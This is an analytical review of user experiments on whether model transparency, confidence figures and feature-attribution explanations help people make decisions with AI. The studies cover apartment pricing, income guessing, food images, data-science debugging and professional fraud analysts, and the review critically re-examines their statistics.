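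Seeing the coefficients may have had some effect on how closely people followed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues include tables that compare the two open models, combined, with the two black boxes. In the third experiment, people gave the open models more weight (p = 0.001), but in the first, they deviated slightly more from the open models on typical apartments (p = 0.016). These effects are small and point in opposite directions, so neither is a good reason to expect people to trust an open model more or less elsewhere.

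The mistake results changed too. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients now corrected the model about as much as everyone else (p = 0.847). The researchers suggested two possible reasons for the difference from the earlier experiments:

- Anchoring is the tendency for a number in view to pull an estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People with the open two-feature model guessed well, so that number was close to the inflated price. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate.
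- Information overload here means too many items on a screen competing for attention. Participants who were looking at coefficients may not have noticed the three bathrooms. Estimating the price before seeing any model would have given them a chance to notice.

### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested these explanations on 800 new people, using only the two-feature model. Participants were not asked to guess the model's prediction, which removed the suspected anchor. They saw two invented apartments, the earlier one and a new one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants also saw a red message above these apartments pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

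| Comparison | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| With the message or without it | more correction with it (p < 0.001) | more correction with it (p < 0.001) |
| Open model or black box, no message | less correction with the open model (p < 0.001) | less correction with the open model (p < 0.001) |
| Open model or black box, with the message | no significant difference (p = 0.996) | no significant difference (p = 0.101) |

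Anchoring on a guess at the prediction cannot fully explain the effect of the open model, because the effect also appeared when participants made no such guess. The message almost removed the effect, at least for the larger apartment.

The evidence for the smaller apartment is weaker than it looks in the table. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. If the estimates varied about equally in all the groups, the published statistics imply that the message reduced the effect of the open model for the larger apartment (p of about 0.01), but it may not have done so for the smaller one (p of about 0.19).

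### Is information overload the right explanation?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe the harm as "seemingly due to information overload", and they are right to be cautious. Their explanation is supported by results for typical apartments in the first two experiments, where people who saw the open eight-feature model, which had the busiest screen, were the least able to simulate the model, followed it least and made the largest errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

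The results for the three-bathroom apartment do not fit so well with the idea that too many numbers hid its odd layout. If that were the cause, the average estimate should have been closest to the inflated price among people who saw the open eight-feature model, but in both the first and second experiments it was closest among those who saw the open two-feature model. Anchoring explains that result better, since these people were the best at guessing the model's prediction. The fourth experiment removed the anchor but did not include the eight-feature model, so it could not test whether seeing more numbers makes people miss more.

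Another possibility is that a formula makes a price seem justified. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can check that the sum is right without asking whether a third bathroom in a tiny apartment is worth that much. The red message would help here too, because it told people to think again about the feature that had misled the model. The researchers collected no data on what participants looked at or how they reasoned. A placebo display with as many numbers would help distinguish overload from false reassurance.

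The paper's practical suggestions depend less on the cause. It recommends warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone requests it. The warning is harder to provide in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and never showed the message on an ordinary one. A real program would have to detect unusual cases itself, and users might learn to ignore the warning if it gave many false alarms.

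### From online participants to professionals

The experiments are good evidence that how a model is presented can change what people do with it. The design rules out differences in accuracy as the cause, the samples were large, and the harmful effect appeared in three separate groups of participants. The researchers published their data and code. Given these results, it is not reasonable to assume that showing users a formula will help them catch mistakes.

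The same result is much less certain for a professional valuer. The participants were lay people who had no money at stake in the accuracy of their answers and used a linear model for a single session. A valuer might immediately notice three bathrooms in 726 square feet, or might have learned to trust the software and look less carefully. The experiments also did not test SHAP, LIME or any other post-hoc explanation.

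The main result about mistakes is based on very few apartments. The 726-square-foot apartment appeared in all four experiments, and the only other invented apartment was unusual in the same way. Neither has a sale price, so "correction" means moving away from a figure that the researchers had good reason to think was too high. The experiments also tested only one kind of mistake, in which a reasonable formula is applied to an unusual apartment. A warning about unusual cases would probably not have helped people catch the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, because patients with asthma are not unusual.

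The researchers benefited from an open model, because they found their trap by reading the coefficients and seeing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone inspecting a model before release has time to consider what each coefficient implies, while a participant pricing an apartment has other information to attend to. Rudin's case for interpretable models therefore holds up better in these experiments as advice to developers than as a prediction about users.

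Later studies of home prices extend this work but don't repeat its central comparison. *(De)Noise* (2024) used the same New York data and a linear model's advice but studied inconsistency between people's estimates. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) draws on an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which 437 people priced houses from Ames, first alone and then with an AI's help. Some saw only a prediction, while others also saw SHAP values. The experiment used 240 real houses and their sale prices, so it didn't depend on one invented apartment.

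*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) is consistent with the finding that people would often do better to accept the model's price. Its participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. However, they chose when to rely on themselves, and may have done so on houses that were harder to price.

Explanations that use similar cases may make mistakes easier to correct. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud while estimating values with their help. One noticed that the AI's predictions for the similar houses were all below their actual prices, and so raised the estimate. Another checked only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then followed the AI's price. That check would not have caught the three-bathroom mistake, because an extra bathroom does usually raise a price and only the amount was absurd.

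The closest evidence about professionals comes from Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*. They asked people from the real-estate industry to estimate listing prices for real German apartments and paid them based on their decisions. Participants had no AI help, predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. The explanations changed how people interpreted the information they had. A working-paper version reports that users shifted the importance they gave each feature towards what LIME showed them, and adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which suggested confirmation bias.

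Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found this in a small trial before their third experiment. After people had used the open two-feature model, the estimates they made before seeing its predictions moved closer to those predictions, probably because they had learned its coefficients. This is useful training for valuing ordinary apartments, but a valuer who learns that every bathroom is worth $350,000 could repeat the model's mistake when working without it.

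## Experiments in which people guess incomes with a model's help

Experiments on the Adult dataset have tested whether it helps to show people how confident a model is in each prediction, or to explain why it made that prediction. Either might improve trust calibration, which means relying on a model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. In the main experiment, confidence figures improved calibration and explanations did not, but neither made people's final answers measurably more accurate.

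### Showing the model's confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight features of each person. Each feature had a number beside it showing how many out of ten people with that value had a high income. For executives and managers, for example, the number was 5. Zhang and colleagues added these numbers to give lay people some of an expert's background knowledge.

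Participants practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, each in four steps:

1. The participant guessed the person's income category.
2. The participant saw some information about the model, which depended on their group.
3. The participant chose either their own guess or the model's prediction as the final answer.
4. The program showed whether the participant and the model had been right.

Participants received a flat $3, plus five cents for each correct final answer and minus two cents for each wrong one. The eight groups of nine people differed in whether they saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction before choosing, and whether the model used marital status. People who did not see the prediction had to decide without it whether to hand the case over to the model.

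The participants' own guesses were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's. The model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test data, but the researchers chose many hard cases for the experiment. They drew equal numbers of cases from five ranges of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The midpoints of those ranges average 75%, and the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so it would be expected to get about 75% of these cases right.

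People who saw the model's confidence figures chose its answer more often (p = 0.035), mainly when its confidence was above 80%. People who did not see them trusted the model about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it. The confidence figures therefore helped people judge when to trust the model, but the final answers were no more accurate.

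### Why better calibration did not help

Zhang and colleagues think that calibration made no difference because the same cases were hard for people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, most participants already agreed with its prediction, so they had few answers to change. The model was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, so their own guesses were no better even when its confidence was low, although the gap was smaller for these hard cases.

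In an invented example, two people each guess correctly 65% of the time, and each works with a model that is right 75% of the time. The model is confident about half the cases and unsure about the rest.

| | Model confident | Model unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Person who finds the same cases hard | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Person with different knowledge | 50% | 80% | 65% |

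These two people are equally accurate on average, but the model's confidence helps only the second. If they rely on that confidence alone to decide between the model's answer and their own, the first can do no better than follow the model every time, which gives 75% accuracy. The second can reach 85% by following the model only when it is confident.

Zhang and colleagues' account fits their results, but they did not test it by recruiting people with useful knowledge of their own. Half the participants worked with a model that ignored marital status, and the researchers told them that they had this extra information. However, leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave people little advantage.

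Any study of income guessing is a limited stand-in for expert work because participants have little information that the model lacks. They see columns that the model can also use, and in this case even the background numbers came from the model's training data. They can't question the person in the row, and few people know much about pay in 1994. A doctor can examine the patient and a loan officer can ask for another document, so these experts may be right where the model is wrong. A null result on Adult is therefore weak evidence that confidence figures or explanations would fail to help experts. A positive result might only show that lay people had learned to defer to a better-informed model.

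### What nine people can show about explanations

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of Shapley values. They compared nine new people who used the chart with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only predictions and one that had also seen confidence figures. The people who saw the chart chose the model's answer about as often as those who saw only predictions (p = 0.66), whether the model was confident or not. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.457), though it was lowest in the group that saw the chart.

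The experiment had so few people that it could have detected only a very large benefit. Each person judged 40 cases, so luck alone would make equally skilled people's scores vary with a standard deviation of six or seven percentage points. The true difference between two groups of nine would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations, or at least nine points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting a five-point improvement from explanations would have been only about 30%. The null result is therefore some evidence against a large improvement but little evidence against a modest one. The nine people also joined separately instead of being randomly assigned alongside the others, so the groups may have differed from the start.

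The contrast with confidence figures is more informative, because those did change behaviour in a group of the same size, but the evidence is weaker than Zhang and colleagues report. They give p < 0.001 for the difference between confidence figures and explanations in how often people chose the model's answer. The overall comparison of the three groups gave only p = 0.028, and their follow-up test could not produce a value below 0.001 from the same averages and margin of error. They probably counted each person's results at the five confidence levels as separate observations.

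Zhang and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the chart did not help because participants checked whether the longest bars made sense instead of adding up all the bars. A total near zero means that the model's confidence is low. In two low-confidence examples that they show, marriage was the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason is sensible, and it would often appear for confident predictions too.

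*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test with 300 people. Half judged incomes from Adult, with the threshold raised to $88,000 to allow for inflation, and half used the COMPAS criminal records to predict who would reoffend. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw an AI's predictions, and 50 saw predictions with explanations. The explanations were anchors, rules listing a few feature values that almost guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are.

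People guessed incomes more accurately with predictions alone than without help (p < 0.01), but adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). Groups of 50 give a good chance of detecting a difference of about six points, so this result is much stronger evidence than Zhang's against a large benefit from explanations, though it doesn't rule out a small one. On COMPAS, neither predictions nor explanations made a significant difference.

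Only one of the 100 people who guessed incomes with the AI's help was more accurate than the AI. On COMPAS, 13 of 100 people were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 13 had seen no explanations. The COMPAS model was right 69% of the time, compared with 84% for the income model, so it was easier to beat by luck. The income result fits Zhang and colleagues' account, since people who have the same information as a more accurate model can rarely improve on its answers.

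### Predicting what the model will say

Hase and Bansal used Adult to test whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with Adult, some with short film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, and a few with both.

The students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

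Each student used one of five kinds of explanation for a given dataset. LIME and anchors were two of them. Prototype explanations showed the most similar known case, and decision boundary explanations showed a series of changes that would reverse the prediction. The composite combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw the explanations, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Adult |
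|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (p = 0.834) | +11.25 (p = 0.014) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (p = 0.704) | +5.01 (p = 0.234) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (p = 0.421) | +1.68 (p = 0.711) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (p = 0.756) | +5.27 (p = 0.271) |
| Composite | +3.80 (p = 0.486) | +0.33 (p = 0.952) |

LIME on Adult is the only one of the ten results below the usual threshold of 0.05. If no explanation had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

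$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.014 in ten tests would be about 13%. A simple correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, which LIME's result does not meet. These figures are approximate because the tests were not fully independent: some students took part twice, and everyone working with the same dataset saw the same cases. LIME's result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not a firm finding.

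The small sample adds to the doubt, since the 39 completed tests were spread over ten pairings of explanation and dataset, an average of about four each. The composite included LIME's explanation, yet accuracy on Adult hardly changed when students saw it. The additional material may have distracted them from LIME, or LIME's gain may have been luck. Students also saw the same cases twice, so practice could have contributed to LIME's gain, but the tiny gains with prototypes and the composite suggest that it did not help much.

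Hase and Bansal also regrouped the same responses by type of test. This produced a second statistically significant result, a gain of 9.53 points for prototypes in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). LIME's gains were no longer significant for either type of test, because this grouping combined the Adult results with those for film reviews.

Students' ratings of an explanation had no clear link to whether they then predicted the model's output correctly. On Adult, they rated LIME highest, at 5.36 out of 7, and the composite second, at 5.10. On the same dataset, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

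### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

LIME may not help people judge incomes even if it helps them predict a model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two kinds of task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time.

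One group of 183 people knew the real fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In a separate experiment, 65 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone in both groups saw two styles of explanation. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
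|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People predicting the AI preferred similar plates, while people making their own decisions preferred the other style. Accuracy at predicting the AI was the same for both styles, but people making their own decisions caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes with similar plates (p = 0.01). A designer who tested only prediction accuracy would have missed that advantage, and one who followed the preferences of people making decisions would have chosen the worse style. The people predicting the AI preferred the better style, but a designer could not have known it was better without the second experiment.

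Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's output, but can ignore it when making a decision. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as most people did in the prediction task.

The experiments used only one task and a simulated AI, but the researchers repeated both and obtained the same main results. These findings also agree with the apartment experiments, where being able to predict the model's output barely helped people estimate prices. Hase and Bansal's result for LIME is therefore not evidence that LIME would help anyone decide who has a high income.

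In the nutrition task, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations (p = 0.02). But a person who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right 75% of the time.

### Data scientists and an altered copy of Adult

Developers also use explanations to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with 11 data scientists and a copy of the Adult dataset with deliberate faults. Six participants used an additive model from InterpretML, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers chose the faults after interviewing six other data scientists about their everyday work.

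| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | 10% of high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | a question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | education appeared as both a category and a number | 3 of 11 |
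| Arbitrary categories | weekly hours were grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples for debugging | a question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The question itself almost revealed the problem that participants noticed most often. Most participants missed the altered ages, which should have been visible because they made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly age 38. The redundant education columns were already in the Adult dataset.

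Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, although all had received a tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants also tended to favour deploying the model despite noticing suspicious results, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Kaur and colleagues followed up their main findings with a survey of 197 data scientists.

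The main test had only 11 participants and no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether the tools helped or hindered them. But it is a better use of Adult than income guessing, because the participants were the kind of people who use these tools at work, and the researchers knew the right answers, having planted most of the faults themselves. It also doesn't matter here that Adult records incomes and not decisions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study that observed and interviewed 23 data scientists, also found differences by experience. Novices used such tools out of curiosity, while efficiency and caution guided the experts.

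### The average effect of explanations on decisions

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions, including Alufaisan and colleagues' income experiment. It excluded studies that asked people to predict a model's output. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

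In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, 0.09 is one point, or one more correct answer in every hundred. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

Zhang and colleagues had nine. Their null result and Alufaisan's are both compatible with Haag's average.

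The true average may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems like unclear randomization or selective reporting. The estimated effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a nonsignificant 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. The estimates for feature attributions (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ significantly from one another.

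Recent experiments on other tasks mostly give similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and 3.8 with another. The p-value of 0.025 is from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.05. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people relied on an AI much more when its confidence was high, but that feature-based explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. The p-value for accuracy was 0.035, so the researchers evidently used a stricter threshold than 0.05. By that standard, the effect of prototypes in Hase and Bansal's study would not have been significant.

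Explanations can also make calibration worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI when a language model explained the AI's predictions. Much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether explanations help most when the AI is wrong and did not find that they do, but with only 27 participants it could not rule out a large difference in either direction.

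Some explanations help a great deal. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts worked on real tasks with an AI, with or without heatmaps that explained its predictions. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows experts where to look, so they can check that spot themselves, whereas someone who reads that marriage raised a predicted income has nothing further to check.

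Practice with feedback might make explanations more useful. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, although the interval around that estimate included zero. Because the studies weren't comparing against the same AI without explanations, the negative figure does not show that explanations did harm. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

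In the Adult experiments, both Zhang and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still made no significant difference. Feedback can teach people when a model tends to be wrong, but to correct it they also need information that the model lacks.

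## Explanations for professional fraud analysts

Fraud analysts check online purchases that a model has marked as suspicious and decide whether to let them through. They know far more about their task than the people who guessed incomes, and their mistakes cost a merchant money. Researchers from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, worked on three linked studies of whether explanations help these analysts. None found a reliable improvement in decisions, and the two later ones found that explanations made people more confident.

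### Three analysts and a sample that was half fraud

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional analysts who already used the system under test. An online retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score. The system automatically approves low-scoring purchases and rejects high-scoring ones, and the analysts review those in between. They look at details such as the billing and shipping addresses, the buyer's device and the card's history. Every case in the experiment came from this middle range, so the model was unsure about all of them.

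The analysts first reviewed 200 purchases with only the transaction data. They then reviewed another 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 more that also had an explanation of the score. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each supplied 300 of the explanations. TreeInterpreter adds up how the score changes along the branches of each decision tree. Every explanation showed six features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

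| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

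Analysts who saw the score as well as the transaction data worked faster than with the data alone, but their accuracy was 11 points lower (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10). Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points, which was not statistically significant and left it below the level with the data alone. The published figures imply an average gain of about seven points across the three explanation methods, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 15. Practice may account for part of this gain, because the analysts always saw the explanations last.

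Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent, and this affects the ranking. At every stage, the analysts approved about three-quarters of the purchases or more. That is a sensible habit when most purchases are honest, but it leads to many errors when half of them are not. Among the purchases that this retailer's analysts normally review, about 15% are fraudulent. The accuracy at that rate follows from the other columns of the table:

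$$\text{accuracy} = 0.15 \times \text{frauds caught} + 0.85 \times (1 - \text{legitimate orders rejected})$$

The finding that analysts are most accurate without the model depends on an artificial mix of cases. If they had caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate orders in a realistic mix, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations.

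The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. On average, fewer than a quarter of the features in a LIME explanation also appeared in TreeInterpreter's explanation of the same purchase. Yet the analysts' accuracy with these two methods differed by only two points, so they may have made little use of the explanations' content. The experiment did not include placebo explanations, which could have tested this.

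### Counting lost dollars

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made it more like the real job. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%. They let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, who can contact the customer. They judged decisions mainly by time and money.

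Accuracy treats a mistake about a $50 order and a mistake about a $900 order as equally bad. Percent dollar regret (PDR) instead measures the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, rejected}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+ \sum_{\text{fraudulent, accepted}} \alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1 + \lambda)\,v_i}$$

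Here $v_i$ is the value of order $i$. Rejecting a legitimate order loses the sale only with probability $\beta$, since some customers will pay with another card. It loses the customer for good with probability $\delta$, and $\lambda$ is the value of that customer's future orders as a multiple of this order's value. Accepting a fraudulent order costs $\alpha$ times its value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

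In an invented example, a merchant receives legitimate orders of \$100 and \$900 and a fraudulent order of \$50. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, rejecting a legitimate order costs 0.6 times its value, and perfect decisions would earn 2 × \$1,000 = \$2,000.

| Decisions | Correct | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the \$100 order, accept the \$900 order and the fraud | 1 of 3 | 0.6 × \$100 + 3 × \$50 = \$210 | 10.5% |
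| Reject the \$900 order and the fraud, accept the \$100 order | 2 of 3 | 0.6 × \$900 = \$540 | 27% |

An analyst who made the second set of decisions would be right twice as often but lose more than twice as much money. Amarasinghe and colleagues valued future orders at three times the current order, which would lower the two figures to 5.8% and 18%.

They based that value on how often customers returned and set the other three with the analysts' help, so the measure involves some guesswork. They therefore recalculated the results with other values, such as a fraud cost of one to six times the order's value. No combination produced a significant difference in PDR between the experimental conditions.

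### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions, two of which used placebo explanations. "Random" explanations listed features picked by chance. "Irrelevant" ones listed facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
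|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

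This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). PDR did not fall significantly, because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate orders but caught hardly any more frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than rejecting a legitimate order.

Explanations did not improve accuracy or PDR compared with the score alone, and real explanations did no better than placebos. Average accuracy across the three real methods was 0.2 points lower than with the score alone. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about four points on either side of that difference, so a gain of seven points, as in the 2021 figures, is unlikely.

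The result for PDR is less certain. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and missed frauds probably caused most of the losses. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues report how likely the experiment was to detect the observed differences in decision time, but not how large a difference in PDR it could have detected. The experiment may have missed a real increase or decrease in revenue.

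Accuracy would have been misleading here. It was highest with LIME, which also had the worst PDR, although neither result differed significantly from that with the score alone. An analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. That analyst would also have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, if frauds and legitimate orders had the same average value.

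Explanations also slowed the analysts down, significantly with SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). But the times in the table are hard to interpret because they include a ten-minute penalty for every escalation. The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score seems to save. Without the penalty, the analysts spent about 38 seconds on a purchase with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a placebo. The extra time on placebos, which came last, suggests that the analysts were still reading explanations at that point, although Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that they had learned to ignore them by then.

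### More confident but no more accurate

The analysts rated their confidence after each decision. They gave the top rating 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter. The analysts did not escalate fewer purchases when they had explanations, although more confident people might be expected to.

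With placebos, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse. They could evidently tell a sensible list of reasons from a meaningless one, but the difference had no measurable effect on their decisions. Their opinions of the methods were also unstable. In 2021 they rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly, but in the repeat they were most confident with LIME.

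Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the analysts afterwards. One had stopped using explanations that did not make sense, while another had checked each one carefully. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier purchases and whether the reasons agreed with their team's usual practice, but a list of feature attributions for one purchase does not include this information.

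Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied confidence and accuracy with more people. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from four public datasets and one set of real card payments. The participants saw a risk score, either alone or with a chart of the four largest Shapley values and a short description of each. Each chart used one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which the researchers had also scored in tests without users.

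The public datasets covered maternal health, German credit, home equity loans and income. The paper calls the income data Adult, but it appears to be ACSIncome. The income data has 998,300 training rows, about 20 times the number of people in Adult, and the paper cites Ding and colleagues as the source. The share of people labeled "risk", 63.1%, matches the share with low incomes in the 2018 ACSIncome data, so participants were apparently treating a low income as a risk to detect.

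The table shows six of the eight versions. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version to giving no explanation, while those for clarity compare it to the average explanation.

| How the version fills in missing features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Correct decision | Clear explanation | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
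| Column averages | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Each column drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar rows | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual rows | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with chosen predictions | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. People were also more confident with the version in the last row, even though they found it confusing.

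The accuracy estimates are less precise than this summary suggests. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, the ratio of 1.04 for zeros would be compatible with any accuracy from 68% to 82%, given its margin of error. The study is better evidence that explanations have no large and consistent benefit than that any single version has no effect.

Errors in the model's score affected the accuracy of decisions much more than the choice of explanation did. In the statistical analysis, a one-unit increase in the size of the error cut the odds of a correct decision by about 80%. This suggests that people often followed a wrong score whether or not they had an explanation. The professional analysts were slightly faster than the other participants but no more accurate.

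### Testing the metrics against people's reactions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also asked whether standard metrics could predict how clear people would find an explanation or how confident it would make them. After adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience, they found that none of the metrics was positively associated with either rating. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score but the least clear explanations. Using rows with chosen predictions concentrated the credit on the fewest features, which researchers often assume makes an explanation easier to understand, but participants found the results confusing. In general, participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features.

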